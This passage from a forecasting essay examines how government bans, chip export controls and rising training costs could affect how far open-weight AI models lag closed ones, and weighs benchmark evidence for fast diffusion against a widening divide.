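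Industry mostly opposed it. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter in favour of open weights that Meta, Microsoft and others had signed (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed later. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that most supporters have a business interest, since Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. It also reports that OpenAI, which sells closed models, told the *New York Times* that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness.

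The government then distinguished open models in general from the conduct of Chinese companies. In late July it backed open weights while accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Its AI framework relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By September, Mozilla wrote, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Bans on particular models remain possible, since the White House reportedly preferred them to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder. The government also chose not to put DeepSeek on its trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions with China, TechRadar reports.

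An American ban would change the last step of the forecast more than the earlier ones. It could force hosts in the United States to drop a model, cutting off American renters, but users elsewhere could still download it. A forecaster should therefore treat American renters as a separate group with a small chance of a much longer delay.

A Chinese restriction would have a much larger effect, because the companies that have led among open models since 2025 are all under one government. If Beijing decided that the strongest models were too valuable or too dangerous to publish, the best remaining open models might be American. Going by Ergo, that would add about three months to the lag at first. So far the companies seem to have made their own decisions to publish, and publishing has won them users all over the world, which gives Beijing a reason not to intervene. The 7 per cent in the forecast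 reflects that, but there isn't enough public evidence to set the number precisely, and a forecaster should raise it quickly if two Chinese developers withhold their flagships at the same time.

### Chips and training costs

Export controls lengthen the lag by limiting how much compute Chinese developers can buy. Tom's Hardware reports that by early 2026 the White House had decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200 processors but not the newer Blackwell generation, after considering options that ranged from flooding the Chinese market to selling nothing.

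Controls take time to work, because developers keep the processors they already have and a new model takes months to train. Each doubling of closed models' compute relative to open ones would add about three months to the lag, and relaxing the controls would shorten it in the same way. Controls don't stop anyone from downloading a finished model, though they can make it harder for Chinese companies to serve one to many users.

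Rising training costs could have a similar effect even without controls. At the speed assumed for Mistral's processors and $5 per processor-hour, the main training run for Kimi K3 would cost about $56 million. Closed models' compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. To keep pace, Moonshot would need a run ten times as large by about early 2028, which would cost roughly $560 million. Prothom Alo reports that Moonshot was seeking $2 billion in new funding in June 2026. The larger run would use more than a quarter of that, before any spending on experiments or staff. Moonshot could still pay for it, but investors may then question why it releases the model for free.

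### Fast diffusion or a widening divide

The best argument for continued fast diffusion is that it doesn't depend on any single company or method. The lead among open models passed between several developers in 2026, and three of them reached GPT-5's level within weeks of one another. Meta's retreat from open weights didn't lengthen the lag. Open developers also publish methods and software along with their models, so each release helps the next developer. Diffusion would stop only if a government acted against all the leading developers at once, or if costs outgrew funding for all of them.

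The argument for a widening gap is that the leaders now have advantages others can't download, including much more compute, private training tasks and their own best models to help with research. Results on hard new tests give it some support. *sudo L7*, a test by the data company Surge AI, gives coding agents 60 tasks that require an experienced engineer's judgment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 per cent and Kimi K3.1 Pro 16.7 per cent, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The company designed and ran the test itself, and 60 tasks is a small sample, but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance.

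The same results complicate the argument, because two closed models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, both scored 16.1 per cent, slightly less than Kimi. If a divide is opening, it may separate Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI from everyone else, including some of the companies with the most compute. The followers would then include rich closed developers who could catch up without publishing anything, and how far open models lag would depend more on whether Chinese developers could match them.

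For now, the evidence for fast diffusion is stronger, because it covers two years and several indices, while the evidence for a divide comes mostly from private tests and recent releases. How long an open model takes to match Fable 5.2's level of 368 will help test both views. A match before the end of March 2027 would be among the fastest so far. If no open model has reached that level by November 2027, the wait will have been longer than any since GPT-4, and later forecasts should use a longer lag.
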